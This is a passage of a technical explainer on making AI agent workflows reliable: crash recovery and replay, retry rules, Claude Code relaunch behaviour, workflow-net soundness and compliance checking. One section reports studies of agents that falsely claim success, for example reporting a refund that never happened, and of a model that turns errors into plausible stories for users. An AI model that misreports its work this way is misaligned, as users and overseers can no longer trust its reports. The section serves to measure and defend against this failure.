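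Delaying an irreversible step is often better than compensating for it afterward. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that holds back external effects until it has checked the whole task. The system could queue all 500 emails while it checked the invoices, which might catch the wrong exchange rates. But the email service could still fail after sending the first 300.

### Resuming by replay

To resume a workflow after the program running it crashes, an engine needs a record of what has already happened. Temporal calls this kind of recovery durable execution and keeps the record in a log called the event history. The developer writes the workflow as ordinary code but puts anything that interacts with the outside world, such as a database query or an email, in a separate function called an activity.

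After a crash, Temporal typically runs the workflow code again from the beginning. For each completed step, including "export orders" and the 300 recorded emails, it returns the recorded result instead of repeating the work. It resumes running activities at email 301, the first step without a recorded result. If that email went out before the crash but Temporal hadn't yet recorded it, the customer may get a duplicate.

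This works only if the workflow code is deterministic, meaning it makes the same calls in the same order given the same recorded results. Suppose the code reads the computer's clock and sends emails before noon but orders printed invoices after. The program crashes at 11:58, after 300 emails, and Temporal replays it at 12:01. The code now requests a printed invoice where the history contains an email. Temporal detects the mismatch and returns an error.

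A language model that chooses the next step causes the same problem, because it may choose a different step on replay. Developers therefore put model calls in activities. Temporal records the model's output, and the replayed code uses it without calling the model again.

Temporal's matching can miss changes that matter to a reviewer, because it compares the type and identifier of each activity with the history, but not its arguments. Suppose the payment deadline is an argument of the activity that sends the emails, and a developer changes it from 30 days to 14 after the crash. If the workflow sends the emails one at a time, the replay succeeds and the last 200 customers get a shorter deadline than the first 300.

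### Steps that fail without an error

Retry rules and compensation work only when the software can detect a failure, but a language model may report success when it has failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund, although the database has no record of one. On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps, such false claims made up 75.8 percent of failures among agents that explicitly reported completion.

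Checking the result before reporting success can make an agent's reports much more reliable. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents using computer-aided design software declared 153 of 156 attempts finished. In 22 of the 156 attempts, the agent produced a valid solid object that failed at least one check of what the user had asked for. When agents had to measure the object before claiming success, this number fell to 5. They also claimed success less often, and 96 percent of their claims were right, up from 64 percent.

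How the system responds to a failed check matters. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents with tool replies that looked valid but contained wrong values. Without protection, 74 percent of the agents' answers were wrong. Warning the agents didn't help much, since they still reported the suspect value in 64 percent of the runs with a warning. When the software withheld the value, only 1.7 percent of the answers were wrong, because the agents gave no answer instead. For the invoice run, a missing exchange rate is better than a wrong one, because the run can stop before anyone receives an invoice.

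Automated checks can still miss many failures. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks. People noticed roughly 70 percent of its silent failures by looking at the output, while the automated checks kept passing during most incidents. In the most dangerous cases, a language model turned an error into a plausible story for the user. This was one system, but it probably had far more tests than most invoice runs do.

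Wei gives a lower bound on the probability that every output is correct when the checks are imperfect. Let p_v be the probability that an output which passes the check for step v is correct. If the checks fail independently, the bound is the product of all the p_v. For six steps at 98 percent each, it is about 89 percent. Independence is a strong assumption, since the same model may make the same mistake in a step and in its check.

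Retrying a model's step can also change its result. Suppose a model computes the invoices in step C, the manager approves them, and a failure then forces the agent to repeat C. The new invoices may differ from the approved ones, but the arrow D → F doesn't show which version the manager saw. The system could save the approved invoices and send exactly those, or ask for approval again.

### Retry, patch, replan

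Wei's Graph Harness allows three recovery actions, which the system has to try in order.

| Action | Typical cause | What the action changes |
|---|---|---|
| Local retry | Network error or timeout | Nothing; the same step runs again |
| Local patch | Unacceptable output or an authorization error | The configuration of that step |
| Replan | Missing dependency or invalid plan | The steps and arrows, in a new version |

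The system enforces the order with a marker on each step, which starts as `pristine` and changes to `retried` and then `patched`. The system rejects a patch for a step it hasn't retried, and rejects a new plan unless it has patched every failed step. If F has a time limit of five minutes per attempt and at most two retries, its attempts can take at most 15 minutes in total.

The order stops an agent from rewriting the whole plan over a brief network error. But it ranks the actions by how much they disrupt the plan, which can differ from how much harm they do. Retrying F would leave the plan unchanged and send 300 duplicates, while a new plan could add a step that sends only the missing 200. Wei proposes stricter retry limits for steps with serious side effects, which would reduce this risk.

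Graph Harness also hides the failure history from the steps, so that earlier errors don't distort a model's reasoning. This makes sense for an analysis step, but a retry of F can avoid emailing the first 300 customers again only if the list of sent emails is among its inputs or in the run's visible state. None of the three actions compensates for what a step has already done, so withdrawing the invoices would require new steps in a new plan.

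### What Claude Code repeats after a failure

When a user relaunches a dynamic workflow that stopped, Claude Code goes through the agents in the order they start. It normally reuses the saved results of completed agents. But if an agent failed, Claude Code reruns that agent and every agent that started after it, even those that had completed. In Anthropic's example, a script starts agents A, B, C and D in that order. If B fails, relaunching the script returns A's saved result and runs B, C and D again.

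Suppose each of these four agents emails invoices to 125 customers. B fails after 50 emails and the others finish, so 75 customers have no invoice. On relaunch, B, C and D send 375 emails. Of these, 75 go to customers who still need an invoice and 300 are duplicates (50 from B and 125 each from C and D). If the agents only read files or wrote analyses, the same rule would waste time and tokens but do no other harm.

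A dependency graph would have no arrows between these agents, so an engine that followed it could rerun B alone. Claude Code instead follows the order in which the script starts its agents. A reviewer therefore has to check that order to work out what a relaunch will repeat, because the dependencies don't show it.

How a user stops B also affects what a relaunch repeats. Stopping only B counts as a failure, so the relaunch repeats B, C and D. Stopping the whole run while B is working doesn't count as a failure. B still starts over, but C and D can return their saved results if they had finished and their prompts haven't changed.

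An agent may also repeat its work without a relaunch. If its output stops arriving for long enough, Claude Code restarts it from the same prompt, up to five times. Each new attempt starts without the previous transcript, but any files already changed stay changed. If an agent stalled after sending the first few emails on every attempt, those customers could get six invoices each.

In a safer workflow, the agents would prepare the invoices and ordinary software would send them, with one idempotency key for each customer and month. A relaunch would repeat the preparation, but the email service would ignore any invoice it had already sent.

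## Can a machine prove that a workflow will always finish properly?

A plain task graph, which has no cycles or choices, can't get stuck if every step that starts also finishes. With a choice, such as whether the manager approves the invoices, some steps may not run, and a later step may wait forever for one of them. A program can search for such problems before the run if the developer writes the workflow as a Petri net, a diagram through which tokens move.

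### Tokens, places and transitions

A Petri net has places and transitions, and its arrows run only from a place to a transition or from a transition to a place. In a workflow, each transition usually stands for a step. A token in a place means part of the job has reached a certain stage, such as "waiting for a decision".

A transition is enabled when each of its input places holds at least one token. An enabled transition can fire, which removes one token from every input place and adds one to every output place. A marking is a distribution of tokens over the places, so it describes the state of the whole job. A marking is reachable if some sequence of firings leads to it from the initial marking.

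A workflow net is a Petri net with one start place and one end place. No transition adds tokens to the start place or takes tokens from the end place. Every place and transition must lie on a path from start to end. A run begins with a single token in the start place.

Suppose step G, which closes the month, has to wait for both the customer side and the ledger side to finish. The net could look like this:

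| Transition | Takes a token from | Adds a token to |
|---|---|---|
| Begin | start | orders wanted, rates wanted |
| A: export orders | orders wanted | orders ready |
| B: fetch rates | rates wanted | rates ready |
| C: compute invoices | orders ready, rates ready | to decide, to post |
| D: manager approves | to decide | to send |
| D: manager refuses | to decide | end |
| E: post to ledger | to post | ledger done |
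| F: send invoices | to send | customers done |
| G: close the month | customers done, ledger done | end |

C adds tokens to two places, so the customer side and the ledger side can proceed in parallel. Approval and refusal take the same token, so only one of them can happen.

### Where should a refusal lead?

In this net, a refusal sends a token straight to the end place. C has also put a token in "to post", so the agent can still post the invoices, which moves that token to "ledger done". The token stays there because G can't fire while "customers done" is empty. The run appears to have finished, but nobody has closed the month.

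Classical soundness rules this out. In a survey of the field, van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues, in *Soundness of Workflow Nets*, list three requirements:

- **Option to complete:** from every reachable marking, the run can still reach the marking with one token in the end place and none anywhere else.
- **Proper completion:** whenever the end place holds a token, all other places are empty.
- **No dead transitions:** every transition can fire in at least one run.

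The refusal violates both completion requirements. In fact, any net with the option to complete also completes properly. If the end place held a token while other tokens remained elsewhere, transitions would have to fire to clear them. But every transition in a workflow net adds a token somewhere, so the last one to fire would put a second token in the end place.

The developer can fix the net by making a refusal add its token to "customers done" instead. There is nothing more to do for the customers, so the label is accurate enough. After C, the net then has seven reachable markings:

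1. to decide, to post
2. to decide, ledger done
3. to send, to post
4. to send, ledger done
5. customers done, to post
6. customers done, ledger done
7. end

From any of the first six markings, the customer token can still reach "customers done" and the ledger token can still reach "ledger done", and then G can fire. Only five markings can occur before C fires, and all of them lead to C. Every transition also fires in some run, so the net is sound.

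The workflow may still post refused invoices. E needs only the token in "to post", which C puts there whatever the manager decides. To prevent this, the developer could have C add a token only to "to decide". Approval would then add tokens to "to send" and "to post", and refusal would add them to "customers done" and "ledger done". Both nets are sound, so soundness gives no reason to prefer the second. The company needs a separate rule that posting must follow approval.

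### Joining the end to the start

A program can check the repaired net by listing its 12 reachable markings, but other nets have infinitely many. The standard solution comes from van der Aalst's *Verification of Workflow Nets*, which reduced the problem to properties that Petri-net researchers already knew how to check.

The method forms a short-circuited net by adding one transition that moves a token from the end place back to the start place, so that a finished run begins again. A net is live if, from every reachable marking, each transition can eventually fire. It is bounded if the number of tokens in each place never exceeds a fixed limit. Van der Aalst proved that a workflow net is classically sound exactly when its short-circuited version, starting from one token in the start place, is live and bounded.

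Suppose first that the workflow net is sound. Every run can end with a single token in the end place, and the extra transition returns that token to the start. Any transition can therefore fire again, so the short-circuited net is live. If the net were unbounded, a run could pass through some marking M and later reach a marking with all of M's tokens plus some extra ones. The firings that lead from M to a proper end would also work from the larger marking, but they would leave the extra tokens behind, which would contradict soundness.

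Now suppose the short-circuited net is live and bounded. Because the extra transition can always fire again, every marking can lead to one with a token in the end place. If other tokens were left over at that point, they would stay in the net for the next round, and repeating the same firings would add as many again. The total would then grow without limit, which is impossible in a bounded net, so nothing can be left over. Liveness also ensures that there are no dead transitions.

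The faulty refusal passes only half of this test. Its short-circuited net is live, but each refusal can leave another token in "ledger done", so twelve refusals could leave twelve tokens there. After a refusal in December, G could use December's leftover ledger token to close January before the agent had posted January's invoices. A real workflow engine would normally keep the two months apart, but the growing number of tokens still reveals the fault.

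### One run or many?

Classical soundness concerns a single token in the start place. Other variants allow several, which represent several cases moving through the same net. Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt (2022), in *The complexity of soundness in workflow nets*, use these definitions:

- A net is **k-sound** if, starting with k tokens in the start place, every reachable marking can lead to exactly k tokens in the end place and none elsewhere.
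- It is **classically sound** if it is 1-sound and has no dead transitions.
- It is **generalised sound** if it is k-sound for every k from 1 upwards.
- It is **structurally sound** if it is k-sound for at least one such k.

Some nets meet one definition of soundness but not another. One example has two middle places, and the only way out needs a token in both. A single token moves back and forth between them forever, but two tokens can always leave together, so the net is structurally sound but not 1-sound. Another example is classically sound, but if it starts with two tokens, they can interfere with each other, and one run gets stuck with only one token in the end place.

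Classical soundness is enough for the monthly invoice run as long as the engine keeps each month's tokens separate. Generalised soundness matters if 400 customers' tokens share one set of places. It also matters when a developer builds a large workflow from smaller ones, because composition preserves generalised soundness but not classical soundness.

### How hard is the check?

The number of markings can grow quickly. If C were followed by 20 parallel checks, each either waiting or finished, those checks alone would have 2²⁰ combinations of states, or more than a million. Better algorithms avoid listing them all, but they can only reduce the work so much.

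Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt proved that classical soundness is EXPSPACE-complete. An algorithm can always decide whether a net is classically sound using memory that grows at most exponentially with the size of the net, and no problem solvable within that limit is harder. Structural soundness is also EXPSPACE-complete. The proof for classical soundness replaces liveness with properties that are easier to check, mainly whether the short-circuited net can always return to its initial marking.

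Generalised soundness is only PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed to check it grows polynomially with the size of the net. This is surprising because the property must hold for infinitely many values of k. But a net that fails for some k also fails for a fairly small k, and the algorithm can avoid testing exactly for boundedness, an EXPSPACE-complete problem.

These results describe the worst cases, and many business workflows are much easier to check. In a free-choice net, any two transitions that share an input place have all their input places in common. The repaired invoice net is free-choice because approval and refusal both need only the token in "to decide". A program can check classical soundness for such nets in polynomial time. *Verifying generalised and structural soundness of workflow nets via relaxations* (Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt, 2022) shows that the variants of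 soundness also coincide for these nets, so a free-choice net that is sound for one token is sound for any number.

A small change can take a workflow out of this class. Suppose the developer adds a transition that lets the manager refuse the invoices and cancel the ledger posting in one step. This transition would need tokens in both "to decide" and "to post", while approval would still need only a token in "to decide". The manager's options would then depend on whether the agent had already posted, so the net would no longer be free-choice.

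Checking soundness is coNP-hard even for nets without loops, so no known method is fast on all of them. The difficult cases contain many yes-or-no decisions, with later steps that can run only after certain combinations of answers. Thirty such decisions give more than a billion combinations, and the net is unsound if even one of them keeps the workflow from finishing properly.

Tools often begin by simplifying the net. In the repaired invoice net, a tool can merge approval and sending into one transition. That transition and refusal both lead from "to decide" to "customers done", so the tool can delete one of them. If such steps reduce the whole net to a start and an end, the net is sound. A faulty net usually cannot be reduced that far, and the tool needs another method to analyze what remains.

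For that remainder, the paper on relaxations proposes quick tests that can prove a net faulty. One lets the number of tokens in a place become temporarily negative, and another lets tokens split into fractions. A net that fails either test isn't generalised sound, though the first test requires removing places that no token can ever reach. Passing proves soundness only when the test is the fractional one and the net is free-choice. The experiments used 1,386 process nets from IBM's modelling software, minus the roughly 1 percent that weren't proper workflow nets, along with harder artificial ones. The prototype was competitive with two established tools and showed better signs of scaling to large nets.

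### Cancelling part of a run

Many workflow languages let one step cancel others. Petri nets can represent this with reset arcs. When a transition with a reset arc fires, it empties the connected place, however many tokens are there.

Another way to repair the refusal is to add reset arcs, so that it sends its token straight to the end place and clears "to post" and "ledger done" at the same time. No token would be stranded, and the net would be sound. But if the agent had already posted the invoices, the reset would leave the entries in the ledger, because it removes only the token in the model. Reversing the entries would take a compensating step.

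No algorithm can correctly decide classical soundness for every net with reset arcs, as van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues proved in *Soundness of Workflow Nets with Reset Arcs is Undecidable!* The same is true of inhibitor arcs, which let a transition fire only when a certain place is empty, because they can do everything reset arcs can.

Generalised soundness remained an open question until Blondin, Finkel and colleagues (2024), in *Soundness of reset workflow nets*, proved that it is undecidable too. They also gave an algorithm that takes any net with resets and correctly returns either "1-sound" or "not generalised sound". Some nets fit both descriptions, so the algorithm may not answer the developer's question. Its worst-case running time also grows too fast for immediate practical use.

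The undecidability proof relies on combining cancellation with places that can collect an unlimited number of tokens. The version of the invoice net with resets never has more than one token in a place, so a program can still list all its markings and check each one.

### How often are real process models faulty?

Researchers have applied such checks to the SAP reference model, a collection of process diagrams that the software company SAP offered as a blueprint for firms installing its system. The version from 2000 contains 604 substantial process models. Published error rates for these models differ, at 5.6 percent and 20.9 percent, mainly because the studies defined errors differently.

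The lower figure, at least 34 faulty models, comes from *Detection and Prediction of Errors in EPCs of the SAP Reference Model* (Mendling, Verbeek and colleagues, 2007). They tested for relaxed soundness, which requires only that every step appear in at least one run that finishes properly, even if other runs get stuck. They chose this test because people often draw the expected course of a process and leave out the exceptions, and they describe the result as a lower bound.

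The higher figure, 126 models, comes from *Understanding the Occurrence of Errors in Process Models based on Metrics*, by Mendling, Neumann and van der Aalst. They used two tools to check whether each process could finish from every state it could reach.

A change to the invoice net shows how a model can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose a refusal adds a token to a new place, "refused", and the only way to finish from there is to cancel a posting that hasn't happened yet. The run ends properly if the manager refuses before the agent posts, but gets stuck if the agent posts first. The net has relaxed soundness because every step appears in some successful run, but it lacks classical soundness because some runs get stuck. The stricter test, classical soundness, is more useful when an agent will run the workflow without supervision.

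The study with the stricter test also covered three other collections. Of 2,003 models in total, 215 (10.7 percent) had errors. The rate was 3.3 percent for 935 models from the Austrian financial industry and 25.3 percent for 83 models from consulting companies. Faulty models had 43 elements on average and the others had 18. Over half of the models with more than 48 elements were faulty.

The 2007 study tried to predict errors from features such as the number of branches and joins. Its fullest statistical model classified 95.2 percent of the SAP models correctly, only slightly better than the 94.4 percent that labelling every one error-free would have achieved. It identified only 8 of the 34 faulty models. A model's size and complexity can't replace a check for errors, though they are a reason to run one.

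Many of the errors were mismatches between a split and the join that follows it. If a process takes only one of two branches and later waits for both, it gets stuck. If it starts both branches but continues as soon as either one finishes, the following steps may run too early or twice.

Such mistakes can be expensive. In *Verification of the SAP Reference Models using EPC Reduction, State Space Analysis*, Van Dongen, Jansen-Vullers and colleagues (2006) examined the 40 procurement models and found three incorrect. Followed literally, one model would have allowed payment for goods that never arrived, another would have allowed payment before delivery, and the third would have paid an invoice twice if it arrived twice. The study doesn't report that any company lost money this way. The modelling software's syntax check had found none of the errors.

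Repairing a mismatch takes knowledge of the business. A program can report that a split and a join don't fit together, but either one could be wrong. In the SAP models, the events "deliveries need to be planned" and "delivery is relevant for shipment" appear together in 15 diagrams. Some of these diagrams require both events and others only one. Van Dongen and colleagues suspect that all of them should require both, but leave the decision to someone who knows the process.

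One recruitment model had a deeper problem because it mixed two kinds of case, with one part of the diagram describing a vacancy and another describing an application. A join required one vacancy for each application, so the first application could proceed and all later ones got stuck. The invoice run could have the same fault if a monthly step had to wait for a step that happens once per customer.

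Ordinary workflow nets are poorly suited to such processes because they follow one case in isolation. *Soundness in Object-centric Workflow Petri Nets* (Lomazova, Mitsyuk and Rivkin, 2021) proposes a version of soundness for several interacting objects. Its example is a student project with a team leader, two members and the project itself. The test is whether one object can complete its own life cycle, treating the others as its surroundings. For the invoice run, that could mean checking one customer's path while the other 399 continue.

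The percentages show that experienced people make these mistakes in diagrams meant as examples of good practice. They don't estimate how often an agent's workflow is faulty, because people drew the SAP models more than 25 years ago and a reference model doesn't have to run as drawn.

### Data and decisions

A token in a basic Petri net carries no information. The token in "to decide" is the same whether the invoices come to 10 dollars or 10 million. A sound net can therefore still have data-flow errors, in which steps read or write data at the wrong time.

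| Error | Example in the invoice run |
|---|---|
| Missing data | F needs an approval code, but small runs skip the step that creates it |
| Lost data | The agent replaces the invoice file before E has read it |
| Redundant data | B fetches exchange rates although every order is in dollars |
| Inconsistent data | E adds ledger numbers to the invoice file while the manager is reading it |

A developer can represent some of these errors in the net by adding places for data. Suppose approval adds a token to a place called "approval code", and F needs that token to fire. If small runs go directly from C to "to send", F has no code and can't fire, so the run gets stuck, which an ordinary soundness check will find. This works only if the developer lists what each step reads and writes.

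The basic net can hide errors in decisions because it treats every choice as free, although real choices often follow rules. Suppose one rule sends runs below 1,000 dollars directly to customers, and another sends runs above 1,000 dollars to the manager. A run of exactly 1,000 dollars matches neither rule and gets stuck. The basic net is still sound because it leaves out the rules, so every run can take either route.

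Leaving out the rules can also produce false alarms. Suppose the customer side and the ledger side each look up the manager's decision, and the closing step requires that they took matching routes. A check that ignores data would report that the workflow can get stuck when the customer side follows an approval and the ledger side follows a refusal. This can't happen, because both sides read the same decision.

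Decision-aware methods address both problems by attaching values to tokens and conditions to transitions. Coloured Petri nets are the best-known model of this kind. Adding values greatly increases the number of states. For example, an amount of up to 10,000 dollars, counted in cents, has about a million possible values. For the rules above, though, a program needs to consider only three cases: below 1,000 dollars, exactly 1,000 dollars, and above 1,000 dollars.

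No algorithm can decide soundness for every workflow that can raise and lower several numbers without limit and test whether they are zero, because those numbers can act as places with inhibitor arcs.

Van der Aalst and colleagues defend leaving data out at first. Many decisions depend on human judgement, outside information or a complicated calculation, so a modeller has to treat them as free choices anyway. The same is true when a language model chooses the next step. But a rule with a fixed threshold, such as 1,000 dollars, is available and easy to check, so there is little reason to ignore it.

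Workflows that share resources can also block each other. Suppose December's invoice run has locked the ledger and is waiting for the customer list, while a correction run has locked the customer list and is waiting for the ledger. Neither run can continue, even though each workflow may be sound on its own. To detect this deadlock, the developer has to add places for the locks and check both runs in one net.

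### "Can finish" and "will finish"

Soundness does not depend on how long steps take, so the invoice net is sound whether the manager takes ten minutes or ten weeks. An enabled transition may fire, but the basic model does not require it to. If the manager never answers, the token stays in "to decide" and the month stays open.

A developer can model a missed deadline by adding a third outcome, "no answer in time", which leads to "customers done". The survey's example, a process for handling complaints, does the same for customers who don't return a questionnaire. The net still doesn't show how long the deadline is, but the check now covers what happens after it passes.

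Loops raise a similar problem. Suppose a refusal sends the invoices back for correction and then to the manager again, with no limit on the number of rounds. The net is still sound, even though the manager could refuse forever, because approval remains possible after every refusal.

Van der Aalst and colleagues assume strong fairness to conclude that a sound workflow will eventually finish. Under this assumption, every transition would fire infinitely often in a run that never ended, so a manager who could approve the invoices couldn't refuse them forever. They consider this reasonable because people, applications or outside events make the choices, and because defining soundness without it would make every workflow with a loop unsound.

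The assumption is harder to defend for an agent. A language model that misreads the manager's objection may make the same correction every time, giving the manager the same reason to refuse. A limit on the number of rounds makes the fairness assumption unnecessary, as long as the manager answers, every other step finishes, and the workflow can still finish properly after the last refusal, for example by putting a token in "customers done".

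## Can a plan be checked against rules about the order of steps?

A workflow can be sound and still let the agent post invoices to the ledger before the manager has decided. To prevent this, the company needs a compliance rule, a requirement on the order or presence of steps. A program can check a rule written in a formal language against every order of steps the plan permits.

### Three kinds of rule

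The usual language is temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Researchers first used it for programs that may run forever. A business process ends, so its rules need the version for finite runs that De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, analyze. Suppose a run is a list with one step at each position. At any position in the list:

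- **always p** means that p is true there and at every later position.
- **eventually p** means that p is true there or at some later position.
- **p until q** means that q is true there or later, and p is true at every position before that.
- **p weak-until q** means either "p until q" or "always p", so q may never happen.

A run obeys a rule if the formula is true at the first position. (The usual symbols for these operators include G, F and W, which already have other meanings in the invoice example, so the formulas here use words.)

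Most rules take one of a few forms. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett collected 555 formal requirements from at least 35 sources and found that 92 percent fitted their short list of patterns. The requirements were for systems such as communication protocols and avionics, so the figure may differ for company rules. Three of the patterns cover much of what the invoice run needs.

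| Pattern | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | always (not p) | The agent never deletes a ledger entry |
| Precedence | (not q) weak-until p | No posting before the manager's decision |
| Response | always (p ⇒ eventually q) | After computing the invoices, the agent gets a decision on them |

Precedence and response are easy to confuse. Specification Patterns' *Response Property Pattern* notes that response allows an effect without a cause, so the response rule in the table would still hold if a manager decided on invoices that nobody had computed. Precedence allows a cause without an effect, such as a decision with no posting after it.

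A run can also obey a rule because the rule never applied. If the export fails and the run stops after step A, it obeys both rules. *Exploring Business Process Deviance with Sequential and Declarative Patterns* (2021) therefore counts a response rule as activated only in runs where its trigger occurs. A report that 100 percent of runs obeyed a rule means little if only a few of them activated it.

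### The approval rule

With D for the manager's decision and E for posting to the ledger, the approval rule is

(not E) weak-until D

A reviewer can check one order by reading it from the left until D or E appears. If D comes first, the order obeys the rule.

| Order | Obeys the rule? | Possible with an arrow D → E? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E, F | Yes | Yes |
| A, B, C, D, F, E | Yes | Yes |
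| A, B, C, E, D, F | No | No |
| B, A, C, D, E, F | Yes | Yes |
| B, A, C, D, F, E | Yes | Yes |
| B, A, C, E, D, F | No | No |

Two of the six orders break the rule. Adding an arrow from D to E removes exactly those two and leaves the other four.

But the new arrow, like the arrow from D to F, would let the agent go ahead after a refusal. The formula would too, because a refusal counts as D.

To fix the formula, the company has to treat approval and refusal as different events. The rule then becomes "(not E) weak-until approve", and sending the invoices (F) needs the same rule. The run A, B, C, refuse, E, F breaks both rules. To fix the plan, the developer has to add a condition so that only an approval leads to E and F. A checker can't detect that this condition is missing if the plan represents both outcomes as a single event called "manager decides".

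### How a checker finds a violating run

A program could test every possible order of the steps, but ten independent steps can run in 3,628,800 orders. Model checkers avoid testing each one by searching for a single run that breaks the rule.

The checker first negates the rule. For the original approval rule, the negation is "E happens before any D". It then turns this into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a run one step at a time and changes state as it goes. Three states are enough here:

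- **waiting**, where neither D nor E has happened yet
- **safe**, which the automaton enters if D happens first and never leaves
- **violated**, which it enters if E happens first and never leaves

The automaton accepts a run that ends in "violated", so it accepts exactly the runs that break the rule.

Next, the checker combines the automaton with the process model, so that each combined state consists of the set of finished steps and the automaton's current state. The search starts with no finished steps and the automaton in "waiting". After A, B and C, the automaton is still in "waiting", and the graph allows either D or E next. D moves the automaton to "safe", and E moves it to "violated". After E, the run can finish with D and F, so the checker shows the reviewer A, B, C, E, D, F as an order that breaks the rule.

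The invoice graph has 12 reachable combined states. With the arrow from D to E, it has nine, and the rule is not violated in any of them, which proves that every permitted order obeys the rule. Ten independent steps can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, but there are only 1,024 sets of finished steps to combine with the automaton.

The ancestor test would give the same answer for this rule and this graph. The automaton method is more useful because it also works for response rules, branches and loops. If the process is a workflow net, the checker uses the net's markings instead of sets of finished steps.

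The example run makes the problem easy to see, but the run itself may be unlikely. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (López and Hildebrandt, 2024), a review of the field, notes that some of the violating runs that model checkers return are possible in theory but uncommon in practice. A reviewer still has to decide whether such a run matters. The invoice run does, because the manager normally takes longer than the posting.

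### A model made only of rules

A task graph lists the steps that can come next. Declare, a modelling language for business processes, lists rules instead and allows anything that breaks none of them. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) calls this an "open" approach because the people or programs doing the work can choose how to proceed as long as the finished run obeys the rules. A Declare model with only the approval rule would let the agent export the orders five times or send the invoices first.

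A list of rules can also describe a workflow exactly. Barbaro, Varricchione and colleagues (2025), in *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells*, translate any sound workflow net that never has more than one token in a place. The method produces one rule for each place, using only three templates:

- For the start place, the transitions that take its token can happen at most once in total.
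- For the end place, the last step of the run must be one that adds a token there.
- For any other place, a step that takes a token needs an earlier step that added one, and no step may have taken that token in the meantime.

The last template is called alternate precedence. The template for the end place uses the formula "always eventually p". De Giacomo and Vardi explain that in a finite run this formula means only that p is true at the last position. In an endless run, it would mean that p happens again and again.

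The repaired invoice net from the soundness check has 11 places, so the method gives 11 rules. Four of them cover exporting the orders, fetching the rates and computing the invoices. These are the other seven, where "new" means that no earlier step has used it up:

| Place | Rule |
|---|---|
| start | "Begin" happens at most once |
| to decide | Each approval or refusal needs a new C |
| to post | Each E needs a new C |
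| to send | Each F needs a new approval |
| customers done | Each G (closing the month) needs a new F or a new refusal |
| ledger done | Each G needs a new E |
| end | The last step is G |

Barbaro and colleagues prove that the net and the list permit exactly the same runs. The translation took less than 13 milliseconds for each of 12 nets derived from real event logs, the largest of which had 200 transitions.

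The list makes one gap in the invoice net easy to find, because no rule connects E with an approval. The obvious repair is to add "each E needs a new approval", but under the 12 rules, a run in which the manager refuses could then never finish. Closing the month needs a posting, and posting would now need an approval.

The company can avoid this by changing two rules instead of adding one. The rule for "to post" becomes "each E needs a new approval", and the rule for "ledger done" becomes "each G needs a new E or a new refusal". The new rules match the safer net, in which computing the invoices leads only to the manager. Anyone who adds a rule should therefore check that every outcome the company wants is still possible.

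### When checking gets hard

De Giacomo and Vardi show that checking a process model against a formula is PSPACE-complete. However, the exponential growth depends only on the length of the formula, and most compliance rules are short. For example, the approval rule needs only three states. The number of states in the process is often a bigger obstacle, as it is when checking soundness.

The wording of a rule can also affect how much computation is needed to check it. A rule such as "if the agent has posted, the manager has already approved" refers to the past. De Giacomo et al. (2020), in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, found that formulas that refer only to the past can take exponentially less computation to turn into automata. The rules have to be written this way from the start, since converting an existing formula also takes a lot of computation.

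Researchers know more about what makes checking hard when processes are simpler. They consider processes that have no loops and whose branches are properly nested, and they label each step with the facts it makes true or false. An obligation has a trigger, a requirement and a deadline. A process is fully compliant if all its runs meet every obligation, and partially compliant if at least one run does.

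Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest (2020), in *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation*, give a method that checks full compliance in polynomial time, even with many obligations, as long as each trigger, requirement and deadline is a single fact or its negation. The approval rule fits this form:

- **Trigger:** the agent has computed the invoices.
- **Requirement:** the invoices are not in the ledger.
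- **Deadline:** the manager has approved.

The requirement must hold from the trigger until the deadline. If the manager refuses, it must hold until the end of the run.

The problem becomes much harder if a requirement can combine facts with "and", "or" and "not". *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest, 2022) proves that checking full compliance is then coNP-complete, even with a single obligation that applies throughout the run.

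The proof starts with any logical formula and builds a process with one choice for each variable. One branch makes the variable true and the other makes it false, so the runs cover every combination of values. The obligation requires the formula to stay true throughout. The process is fully compliant exactly when the formula is true for every combination, and checking that is a standard coNP-complete problem.

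A hundred simple rules can be easier to check than one complicated rule, because a program can check the simple rules one at a time. A process that always obeys each rule also obeys all of them together. But partial compliance requires a single run that meets every obligation, so the program can't check the obligations separately. Checking partial compliance is NP-complete for several obligations, even when each uses only single facts.

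### Before, during and after the run

A check before the run covers every order the model permits, including ones that may never happen. The same automaton can follow a run in progress. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) pairs common Declare rules with automata for this purpose. If the next tool call would move the approval automaton from "waiting" to "violated", software can block the call. A response rule is harder to enforce because the missing step could still come later. Without a time limit, the monitor may be unable to detect a violation until the run ends.

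Checking the log afterwards covers only what happened. Suppose the manager approves the invoices within a minute every month for a year. Posting takes two minutes, so the decision always comes first and the log contains no violations. The plan still allows posting to finish before the decision, and this will probably happen the first time a meeting delays the manager. However, a log can reveal steps that were never in the plan.

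Augusto, Awad and Dumas (2021), in *Efficient Checking of Temporal Compliance Rules Over Business Process Event Logs*, developed a method for such checks. Each event in the log has a case, an activity and a time. The program reads the log once and stores the time between each pair of events in the same case. An auditor can then test a new rule, such as "invoices go out within two days of approval", without searching the whole log again. In tests on 20 real logs, the method was fast enough for interactive use.

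The result depends on which times the log records. Augusto and colleagues' basic definitions use each activity's finishing time, although their method can also handle start times. Suppose posting takes 12 minutes instead of two, so that the agent starts at minute 10 and finishes at minute 22, and the manager decides at minute 20. A log of finishing times would put the decision before the posting, even though the agent started posting ten minutes before the manager decided.

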